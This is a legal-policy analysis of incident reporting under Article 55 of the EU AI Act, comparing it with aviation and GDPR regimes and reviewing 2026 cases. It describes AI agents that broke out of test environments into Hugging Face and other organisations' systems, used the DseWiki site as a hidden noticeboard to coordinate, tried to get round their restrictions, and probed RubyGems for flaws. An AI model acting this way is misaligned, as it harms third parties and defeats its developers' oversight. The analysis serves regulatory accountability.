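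A pilot who talks to investigators has some assurance that the statement won't be used as evidence for another purpose. But a court or another competent authority can order disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to the current and future investigations. The AI Act has no comparable investigative body, so the same office would check a provider's account of a fatal accident and prepare any case for a fine.

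Regulation 376/2014 covers a much larger number of less serious events, and is a closer precedent for the AI Act because it makes many reports mandatory. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff must report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and their organisations then have 72 hours to pass the reports on. The regulation limits how the reports are used rather than who receives them. Each member state chooses the recipient, which may be the aviation regulator, but authorities may not use the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety.

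Member states also may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only because of a report. This rule does not protect wilful misconduct or extreme disregard of an obvious risk, and it does not override national criminal law. The regulator can still demand a repair or a change in procedure, because that improves safety.

These rules show that EU lawmakers consider compulsory reporting compatible with limits on how reports are used, but not that the AI Act needs the same limits. Much of Regulation 376/2014 is meant to protect individuals, such as a mechanic who might lose a job after admitting to a loose bolt. An AI provider is a company with lawyers, and it can weigh a fine against other costs. It may be less afraid than the mechanic, but it may also be better at writing a report that reveals little.

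### Data-protection authorities receive breach notices and can fine

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation that loses control of personal data must notify its national data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of the breach. No notice is required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The same authority can fine the organisation for weak security, late notice or both.

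Companies do report to authorities that can punish them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission counted about 7,800 valid breach notices in its annual report for 2024, and its French counterpart, the CNIL, counted about 5,600 in the same year. Both totals were higher than the year before, and many of the reported breaches had not yet hurt anyone. The strongest version of the argument, that fear of fines stops companies from reporting, is therefore wrong.

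The counts don't measure what share of breaches companies report. If an authority receives 7,800 notices, the actual number of notifiable breaches could be 8,000 or 80,000. An increase may mean that criminals stole more data, that companies got better at detecting breaches, or that more companies complied. Raw totals are also a poor measure of the danger to the public. Ireland received more notices than France, which has about twelve times as many people, partly because many multinational companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

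The Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. It could calculate the delay because the company eventually reported the breach. A competitor that never reported a similar breach would not have appeared in the statistics, and would not have been fined unless someone else exposed it.

In December 2024 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €251 million over a breach that Meta had itself reported in 2018. Most of the fine concerned the design of Meta's systems, but €8 million was for an incomplete notice and €3 million was for poor records of the breach. A lawyer could use this case to argue for saying less next time, or could point to the €8 million to argue for a fuller notice.

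American research gives better evidence that reporting to an enforcer can do some good. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, who can sue them. The duty may have encouraged companies to protect data better. But the study also found that companies used a loophole for encrypted data to avoid reporting thefts where the thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

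This gives some support to the claim that companies interpret their duties narrowly. Wei and Heim describe how some car makers did the same, answering the US road-safety regulator in confusing language and denying that faults were safety defects. One later recalled vehicles for the faults it had denied. In the data-breach case, however, lawmakers improved matters with a clearer definition, without having to move the reports to another agency. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also has several gaps, so providers have room to avoid reporting even if they don't fear a fine.

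Data breaches are also easier for outsiders to discover than AI incidents. Stolen data may appear for sale, and companies have to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. But if an agent behaves dangerously inside its developer's own systems, the developer may have the only logs. A developer that doesn't report the incident is then less likely to be caught, so the threat of a fine is less effective.

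### Germany protects the author without a second body

In Germany, organisations have a duty to report data breaches, but the law limits how their reports can be used against them. Under section 43(4) of the Federal Data Protection Act, authorities need an organisation's consent to use its breach notice in proceedings to fine it. Section 42(4) contains a similar rule for criminal proceedings. The notice still goes to the data-protection authority, which can impose the fine.

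Suppose a German clinic reports that someone stole patient records through a server it had forgotten to update. The authority can read the notice at once and order the clinic to update the server. It cannot use the notice to fine the clinic for weak security unless the clinic consents, but it could presumably use a patient's complaint or a security researcher's findings. The clinic would gain nothing by failing to report, because the rule protects only notices.

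It is unclear under the rule whether the protection still applies if the authority discovers the complaint or the findings only because of the notice. The FAA's regulation expressly covers information derived from a report, but the German provision mentions only the notice. Under a narrow reading, the authority could easily avoid the protection by reading the notice and then asking for the underlying records. But a broad reading could let a careless company protect itself by putting everything it knows into a notice, much as Bond's airline told its pilots to file a form whenever in doubt.

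Lawyers have also questioned whether a member state may limit fines under an EU regulation in this way. That doubt would not arise if the EU put such a rule into the AI Act. The national rule's effect on reporting is unknown. It took effect in May 2018, on the same day as the GDPR's notification duty, so there is no earlier period under that duty for comparison.

Set out by the choices in Wei and Heim's framework, the systems differ as follows:

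| | ASRS (US aviation) | Regulation 376/2014 (EU aviation) | GDPR breach notices | Article 55 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Staff and their organisations | Organisations responsible for the data | Model providers |
| Is it mandatory? | No | Yes, for listed occurrences | Yes | Yes |
| Does it require actual harm? | No, and it excludes accidents | No | No, a risk to people is enough | Yes |
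| Who receives the report | NASA, which cannot punish | A body chosen by the member state, possibly the regulator | An authority that can fine | The AI Office, which prepares cases for fines |
| Is the author anonymous? | Yes, after NASA removes the details | Individuals' names stay out of the database | No | No |
| Can the enforcer use the report against its author? | No, except for accidents and crimes | Only in exceptional cases | Yes, but in Germany only with consent | Yes |

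### Why "no admission of wrongdoing" protects so little

The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the GDPR, under which a notice does not automatically lead to a sanction, and adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

Even if the Commission keeps its word, the statement does little for a worried provider. It prevents officials from arguing that a company must have broken the law because it filed a report, but they can still use the facts in the report. In the Belgian case, the Commission could count the days between the complaint and the report and conclude that the provider was late, without treating the report as a confession.

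A bar on using reports would keep those two dates out of the case unless the Commission obtained them elsewhere. Companies could rely on the bar only if it were in legislation. The FAA's original waiver was a policy, so Bond could propose ending it after three years, whereas the FAA's bar on using reports became a regulation in 1979.

### Article 78 keeps secrets but does not limit fines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires officials to treat the information they obtain from providers in line with Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, keep that data secure, and delete it once they no longer need it.

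Article 78's confidentiality rules address a real fear, since a provider may worry less about a fine than about a competitor learning how its safeguards work or a newspaper printing the provider's first, mistaken guess about the cause. But the rules let the Commission's enforcement staff see the information, and they list effective enforcement, including investigations, among the interests that confidentiality is meant to protect. AI Office staff could therefore use the Belgian report to draft preliminary findings against the provider without breaching Article 78, although leaking it to a rival would probably be a breach.

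### Orkem limits questions more than it limits reports

EU law also gives companies a limited privilege against self-incrimination. The leading case, *Orkem v Commission* (1989), arose from an inquiry into a suspected thermoplastics cartel. The Commission ordered Orkem, a French company, to answer questions, and Orkem claimed a right not to give evidence against itself.

The Court of Justice accepted only a small part of the claim. It held that the Commission could compel a company to state facts and hand over documents, even if these helped to prove an infringement, but that it could not compel answers that might amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove that itself. Orkem therefore had to answer questions about when meetings took place and who attended, but not questions that would have made it admit taking part in price-fixing.

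If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider in the Belgian case when it received the complaint and demand a copy, but it cannot make the provider confirm that it "failed to report without undue delay". This limit gives the provider little protection, since the Commission can work out the delay from the copy.

Most of an incident report consists of the kind of facts that Orkem had to provide, such as dates, the harm and the chain of events. The root cause analysis comes closer to an admission, because it has to cover safeguards that failed. But a failed safeguard is not necessarily an infringement, since a provider can manage its risks competently and still have an accident. A court would probably allow the Commission to require the analysis as long as the provider did not have to state that it had broken the law.

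The privilege also concerns only what the Commission may compel, so a signatory that volunteers "we should have reported this sooner" would have difficulty keeping the admission out of the case. In *DB v Consob* (2021), a case about insider dealing, the Court recognised a person's right to remain silent if the answers could lead to a punitive sanction, but it kept a narrower rule for companies. The narrower rule is the relevant one here because the fines under Article 101 fall on providers.

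### What use protection could change

Neither Article 78 nor *Orkem* gives providers enough protection, so real protection would require new legislation. The German approach would suit the AI Act better than the American one in two respects. The AI Office could still read each report immediately and test the model, and nobody would have to pretend that reports from a handful of well-known companies were anonymous.

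Lawmakers would have to decide whether to protect a late report. If they did, the Commission could not use the report's own date as evidence of delay, and the deadlines would be much harder to enforce. They could instead allow the Commission to use a report to prove that it was late or false, but not to prove the underlying fault. In the Belgian case, the provider could then still be fined for the three-day delay, but the Commission could not use its account of why the agent ignored the other sensors in any case about poor risk management.

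Even a well-drafted rule against using a report to fine the company that filed it might do less to encourage candor than its supporters hope. The regulator could still order the company to withdraw a model, which a large provider may fear more than a fine. FAA and EU aviation rules both let the regulator correct a hazard it learns of from a protected report, and an AI regulator would probably need the same power.

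The case is stronger for near misses, because the Commission would give up little evidence that it could otherwise count on receiving. The EU could protect voluntary reports of near misses from being used against the providers that file them, and leave the rules for serious incidents as they are. A provider whose agent had tried and failed to delete backups at forty clinics could then tell the AI Office without supplying evidence for a case against itself.

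## What companies reported in 2026 and what they did not

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of four cases in which AI agents had acted on outside systems in ways their developers said they had not intended or could not fully explain. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, used the German site DseWiki as a noticeboard and targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations. These cases are the best evidence so far of what providers tell the AI Office, but there are only four, and the number of incidents that stayed secret is unknown.

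A company can brief the Commission informally about an incident, in a call or a meeting, or file a formal report under Article 55. It can also publish a blog post, but that does not replace a report to the AI Office. If it says nothing, officials may hear of the incident from a journalist. News articles often use "reported" for phone calls, blog posts and formal filings alike, which has caused some of the confusion about what happened in 2026.

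### May and June: early signs that stayed inside OpenAI

From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems wrote on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to an EFE dispatch in ABC Color, they stored results there, sent each other links and answers, and left clues for later agents. Some also tried to get round their restrictions and to exploit flaws in the site. Four researchers later attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

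Agents also targeted RubyGems in May, though OpenAI and the researchers who exposed the episode disagree about what the agents were trying to do.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed similar behaviour on the company's own network, including an agent using an improvised message board and cases of internet access that the company had not allowed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident and fixed the faults it had found. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' messages mattered, and OpenAI resumed its tests of the models' hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's later technical report showed that it missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

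OpenAI probably had no duty to tell the AI Office any of this in May or June. Nobody has shown that the agents had caused one of the harms in Article 3(49) by then, and the Code does not require a signatory to report a near miss on its own. But these warnings would have been the most useful to a regulator, because the breach of Hugging Face was still some weeks away.

### July: two companies brief the Commission

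From 9 July, OpenAI's agents got into several outside services while looking for answers to a test they could not solve. Hugging Face was the most seriously affected. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had been responsible, though it did not know whose, and said it had told law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the company's agents to the breach the next day, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

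According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. If OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, it must have briefed the Commission that day or the next. The briefing was fast but informal. One of the officials said that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

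On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that its review had found a small number of other cases in which models had got into accounts on outside services. It said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach, and promised to keep notifying the owners of those services. This wording did not rule out smaller incidents that the company had not described.

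Anthropic reportedly began a review of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it said some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. These cases are separate from the test runs at the UK institute, which also involved an Anthropic model. Anthropic told the Commission about the hacking before 30 July, so if the review did begin on 23 July, the Commission heard within about a week of its start.

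Anthropic's disclosure is somewhat better evidence of candour than OpenAI's. By 20 July Hugging Face had published its account and gone to the police, so OpenAI had to expect that investigators would trace the intrusion to it. Anthropic seems to have disclosed its incidents before any outsider had publicly exposed them. But it did so nine days after a competitor's disclosure, when journalists were bound to ask every large developer whether its models had done the same.

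### The Code's deadlines applied to Hugging Face

As a signatory, OpenAI has committed to the Code's deadlines for serious incidents. Lawyers dispute whether the duty covers a breach that happens during testing, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks that this one probably falls outside it. If the duty does apply, and OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the dates are as follows:

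| Step | Time allowed | Due date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Saturday 25 July |
| Initial report, if the only relevant harm is to property or fundamental rights | 15 days | Tuesday 4 August |
| First update, if the initial report went in on 25 July | Four weeks | Saturday 22 August |
| Final report, if OpenAI had resolved the incident by 26 August | 60 days | Sunday 25 October |

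The informal briefing came at least four days before the earliest of these dates. It is less certain that the briefing counts as an initial report. The Act prescribes no form, so OpenAI could argue that a conversation was enough for Article 55. The Code also required OpenAI to supply seven kinds of information. It could have supplied most of them in a written report by 25 July without difficulty, because its public statement of 21 July already named the victim, outlined the chain of events, identified one of the models and listed what the company was doing in response.

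The Commission has not said when the formal report arrived. If it came by 25 July, OpenAI met the deadline on either reading of the Code. If it came between 26 July and 4 August, OpenAI's compliance depends on whether a cybersecurity breach is reportable in itself. If it came after 4 August, it was late on either reading, unless OpenAI could point to exceptional circumstances.

The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, between the two possible deadlines. If OpenAI missed the 25 July deadline, it could argue that the lapse came too early to be punishable. The Commission could reply that OpenAI still owed the report in August.

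The last row of the table is the least certain. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and listed its corrective measures, but it was still strengthening its safeguards and reviewing how its staff had responded. OpenAI could therefore reasonably have considered the breach unresolved for months and sent the AI Office updates every four weeks instead.

All these dates also depend on OpenAI's own account of when it knew. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident on the same day as the company's report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their analysis cannot confirm what OpenAI's staff understood in late May or on 19 and 20 July. If the AI Office decided that the alert of 19 July had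 already made the company aware, each deadline for the initial report would fall a day earlier. The signs in May could not have started the reporting period, because the breach had not yet happened. They matter more to whether OpenAI tracked incidents as carefully as Article 55 requires.

### September: outsiders expose two more cases

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their account of the DseWiki episode. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The company called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued aims their developers did not intend, and promised a framework for disclosing such cases within weeks.

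OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks, according to Reuters reporting summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The same article credits outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, with finding it. Both can be true if someone outside OpenAI noticed the activity first and the company found out before the researchers published. Nobody has publicly established who saw it first.

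If Reuters is right about the timing, OpenAI's leaders probably already knew about the wiki when the company published its post of 26 August, which makes the post look less candid. In it, the company said that agents sometimes left notes in an external system, which other agents then found and used to collaborate. It illustrated this with an example that it called hypothetical but "highly representative". Readers learned nine days later that thousands of agents had taken over a real website.

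The Commission knew about DseWiki by 7 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "fully aware" of the incident. He did not say whether the Commission had first heard from OpenAI, the researchers or the press.

On 11 September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May, including by looking for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws. It is not publicly known when OpenAI first learned of the activity.

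By 18 September the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Commission most likely learned of the incident from the researchers' publication a week earlier, although OpenAI may also have told it something.

Euractiv presents the missing report as a breach of EU rules, but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI did not clearly break Article 55 by not filing a report, whichever account of RubyGems is accurate. If OpenAI's is, there was nothing to report. If the researchers' is, the agents looked for a way to do damage, but nobody has shown that they caused any of the listed harms, so the episode would be a near miss.

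On 16 September OpenAI described further cases of misalignment in a blog post and set out an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. This fulfilled a promise it had made on 5 September. A company's own framework can be stricter than the law, but the company writes it, interprets it and can change it.

### Which incident OpenAI formally reported

News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI filed a report on DseWiki. On 7 September EFE linked the wiki to a report that the Commission had received from OpenAI. The Next Web and PYMNTS did the same, both relying on Reuters. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but neither DseWiki nor RubyGems.

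Regnier's published remarks do not make clear which incident OpenAI's report was about. He was answering questions about DseWiki when, according to EFE, he said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. A journalist who had just asked about DseWiki would naturally assume he meant that incident, but his answer would be equally true if the only report he knew of concerned Hugging Face.

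Euractiv's version is more likely to be right. It was published later, and it treats the three incidents separately instead of assuming that a report concerned the incident a question was about. Euractiv had also covered OpenAI's notification of the Hugging Face breach in a separate article. Its statement about DseWiki links to its article on the Commission's remark that incident reports are not "just a tick-box". The Next Web quotes the same remark as evidence that OpenAI had reported the wiki, so the two outlets seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from one spokesman's statement.

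Bastians and Herbosch also write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. On the most plausible reading of the evidence, OpenAI formally reported that breach but had not reported DseWiki by 18 September. The Commission could remove the remaining doubt by naming the reported incident and the date of the report, without revealing anything technical.

| Incident | When the company knew | When the Commission knew, and from whom | Formal report |
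|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (July) | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | 20 or 21 July, from OpenAI | Yes, on an unknown date |
| Three organisations | By 30 July, after a review reportedly begun on 23 July | Before 30 July, from Anthropic | Probably: the Commission says Anthropic has reported, but not which incidents |
| DseWiki (11 May to 2 July) | Weeks before 5 September, according to Reuters | By 7 September, source unknown | Probably not |
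| RubyGems (May) | Unknown | By 18 September, probably from the researchers' publication | Not by 18 September |

### How the Commission responded

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, after the Hugging Face breach but before the public knew about DseWiki or RubyGems. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal compliance talks. Mondaq says this second set was about training data and copyright, though press coverage often links the figure of 30 to rogue agents.

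The August safety questions were about general practices rather than particular incidents, and receiving them does not mean a company broke the law.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, told a group of European news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026)). She also said that industry warnings about AI wiping out humanity might be partly marketing, and that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market.

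On the same day, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, which the European Commission had convened to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, and whether developers can still monitor what their models do. She told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 14 October, she said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules".

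Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published that morning, went further and said the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' account that the companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents insufficient. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not independently verified this. If the account is correct, the office moved from informal cooperation to using its formal powers, which the UK and US institutes could not have done.

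"Investigating" is probably accurate only in the everyday sense. On 9 November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission always begins by requesting information and could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. This suggests that the Commission had not yet formally opened any.

Virkkunen also revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, this time about the incidents themselves. The office wanted to know:

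- how many incidents there had been, and of what kind;
- which of them had affected Europe;
- which models had been involved;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Public accounts do not show whether these questions were a binding request under Article 91 or a less formal follow-up.

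When asked, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents. But *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, also quotes her as saying that the Commission did not have a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their agents were doing. She said that other companies had had incidents too, but did not name them.

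These statements are consistent if the AI Office received reports on some incidents but not others. They still make the reporting duty look ineffective, because fifteen months after it began to apply, the office was asking two of the largest providers how many incidents they had had.

Virkkunen may also expect companies to report more than the law requires. According to both Portuguese newspapers, she said that companies must always report any incident to the Commission, but Article 55 requires them to report only serious ones. Under her broader standard, OpenAI should have reported DseWiki and perhaps RubyGems. A company could reasonably object that it has to follow the Act rather than a remark to journalists. The difference between her standard and the Act's may explain some of the Commission's disappointment with what it has received.

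By the time Virkkunen spoke, the companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 16 November the office updated the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, on its enforcement work and recent incidents. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions no formal proceedings and describes the Commission as still gathering information. No answer to the questions of 6 November had become public by then.

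### What the record shows about candour

OpenAI and Anthropic quickly told the Commission about the cases in which their agents broke into identifiable organisations. OpenAI seems to have filed no report on the cases in which its agents misused publicly accessible websites. Several explanations fit this pattern, and they would call for different remedies.

Supporters of a separate recipient would expect fear of fines to explain why companies stayed silent. The timing gives this some support, since both briefings took place in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, while the silence about DseWiki lasted into September. But a company that mainly feared fines would have the strongest reason to hide its worst incident, and OpenAI reported its worst, the one involving Hugging Face. It may have seen no point in hiding a breach that the victim had already announced.

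A case in Australia suggests that companies can be slow to report incidents even without a duty to do so. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data from the government agency Services Australia and from three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only in mid-September, at least two weeks later, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. An official review then recommended that Australia consider making such reports mandatory. OpenAI can hardly have feared a fine for breaking a reporting rule, because Australia had not yet adopted one. It may have feared lawsuits, a criminal inquiry or bad publicity, and a rule that protects reports only from fines under the AI Act would not remove those fears.

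The unclear threshold better explains why OpenAI did not report the two cases to the AI Office. Nobody has shown that the DseWiki agents stole anything or caused measurable damage, and OpenAI disputes that the agents on RubyGems tried to do either. Its lawyers could have concluded in good faith that neither case met the definition. Euractiv likewise suggests that the company may be applying a relatively narrow interpretation of "serious incident". That interpretation is convenient for OpenAI, but it is also close to the text. If this was the reason, moving reports to another agency would have changed nothing, because OpenAI would have had no more duty to report there.

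Ignorance explains another part of the record, since a company can't report what it has not noticed. In late May, the people at OpenAI who saw the warning signs were not the people who later handled the security incident. OpenAI also said it could not confirm the claims about RubyGems. That statement may be evasive, or the company's logs may have been inconclusive four months later. Ignorance does not explain why OpenAI kept quiet about DseWiki after its leaders knew.

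It is also partly the company's own doing, since a provider decides how closely to watch its agents. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Outsiders could then look for incidents that the developer had missed. The records would need careful editing, because attackers might learn from them how an intrusion worked.

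Three of the four cases involve OpenAI, which makes it hard to generalise. OpenAI may be unusually careless or unusually closely watched. Providers missing from the record may have had no incidents, or incidents that no researcher has found. The number of reports is not enough to determine which of these explanations are correct.

The answers to the questions of 6 November could help explain why companies did not report some incidents. Suppose a company told the AI Office that it had found twenty incidents and formally reported two. Officials could read the descriptions of the other eighteen and sort them into harmless oddities, near misses and cases that the company should have reported. If most were near misses, the definition would be the main problem. If several had clearly caused serious harm, fear or bad faith would be a more likely explanation. The office would still be relying on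 the company's own list, which would not include an agent that nobody had noticed.

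## Whether the duty covers models that escape during testing

A legal duty to report improves on voluntary disclosure only for the events it covers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems in the same way. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports another case, in which Google said on 18 September 2026 that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details. If the AI Act exempts such tests, the AI Office has no more right to hear about these escapes than the UK institute has. Sending reports to a separate body or limiting how they can be used would not change that.

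A similar gap has already appeared in the United States, where California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that although several jurisdictions already require reports, the public learned of the recent incidents only from outside researchers, developers, hacked companies and government evaluators.

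### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. A university or start-up can therefore test a model without first doing regulatory paperwork.

Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, has a similar exception for models used in "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. This exception arguably goes further than Article 2, which exempts only an activity and so might leave a company with duties for other things it does with the same model. Under Article 3(63), an unreleased model in development is not a general-purpose AI model, so it cannot belong to the systemic-risk class, and nobody has a duty under Article 55 to report what it does.

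Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. He said there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. If a toaster catches fire in the factory, product regulators usually leave it to the fire brigade and workplace inspectors. Unlike a toaster, a model that escapes during testing could cause harm in another country.

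Euronews cited lawyers who think the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach, according to Constantin. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

Four members of the European Parliament agree with the lawyers. They argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express. One of the four, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, which gives his view some weight. But the four were also complaining that the EU had shelved separate rules on liability for AI, so they had a reason to emphasise this gap.

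### The arguments for coverage

The exemption in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a company's servers has clearly left the simulation. But Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather data and check compliance. OpenAI can argue that its agents' accidental escape does not meet this definition, because it had meant them to stay inside an isolated environment and they got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

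Anthropic would find this argument slightly harder to make, because its own configuration mistake left supposedly closed environments connected to the internet. A company that deliberately gave its test agents open internet access would find it harder still. Even if the test counts as a real-world one, the limit on real-world testing removes only the exemption in Article 2, because the exception in Article 3(63) has no such limit.

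The Commission relies more on the idea of a model's lifecycle. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider, before and after release. The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, from that run until the model's retirement. The Act's preamble supports this by referring to the entire lifecycle. The duty to notify the Commission of a very large model before its training is complete also supports it, since that duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to unreleased models at all.

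These arguments are more persuasive for some duties than for others. A provider has to assess a model's risks before release for the assessment to influence the release. The guidelines' list of duties that apply throughout the model's lifecycle includes assessing and mitigating risks but not reporting incidents. A provider could argue that the omission was deliberate. The Commission could answer that a provider can't assess its model's risks properly without keeping track of incidents.

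The Code of Practice takes a similar approach. Signatories accept that risk management covers development before release, and they write a report on each model's risks before placing it on the market. Their commitment to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, so a signatory that did not report an escape during testing might be breaking it. But because the Act's definitions take priority, the commitment probably does not apply to an unreleased model that is not a general-purpose model under the Act.

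### Whether internal use can place a model on the market

The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts even an unreleased model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, an unreleased model could count if a company's engineers used it to write the code for the company's chatbot.

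The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

The essential-processes criterion is hard to apply to tests. Companies test every model they sell, so if testing counted as essential to providing a product, nearly every test would count as placing the model on the market, and the exemption would cover almost nothing.

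The criterion about people's rights looks more promising, because an agent that copies private data affects the people the data describe. But applying it would mean treating the model as having entered the market by accident. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. Gori points to a similar problem under the EU's Product Liability Directive, where a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether an AI company can simply say it did not want the accident, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one.

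Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has argued more broadly that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Neither Article 2 nor Article 3(63) mentions effects on the internal market. An effect in the EU helps to explain why EU law should apply to an American company, but not why an exempt activity stops being exempt.

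Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, makes a better argument for the same result. He told MLex that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording, and a law meant to control large-scale risks would serve that purpose badly if it did not cover an agent that was attacking strangers. A court might still hesitate to fine a company based on a purpose that the wording does not clearly express.

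### How much depended on GPT-5.6 Sol

Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This is plausible even on a narrow reading of the Act, because the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as on a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July 2026, the same day that the attack began, according to Hardwareluxx.

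Article 2 exempts testing before a model is placed on the market. If the release of GPT-5.6 Sol included the EU, that exemption would no longer cover what the model did afterwards, including the main attack over the following weekend. The exception in Article 3(63) would stop applying for the same reason. OpenAI may have tested the model without the safeguards that customers get, but the Commission treats such variants as the same model.

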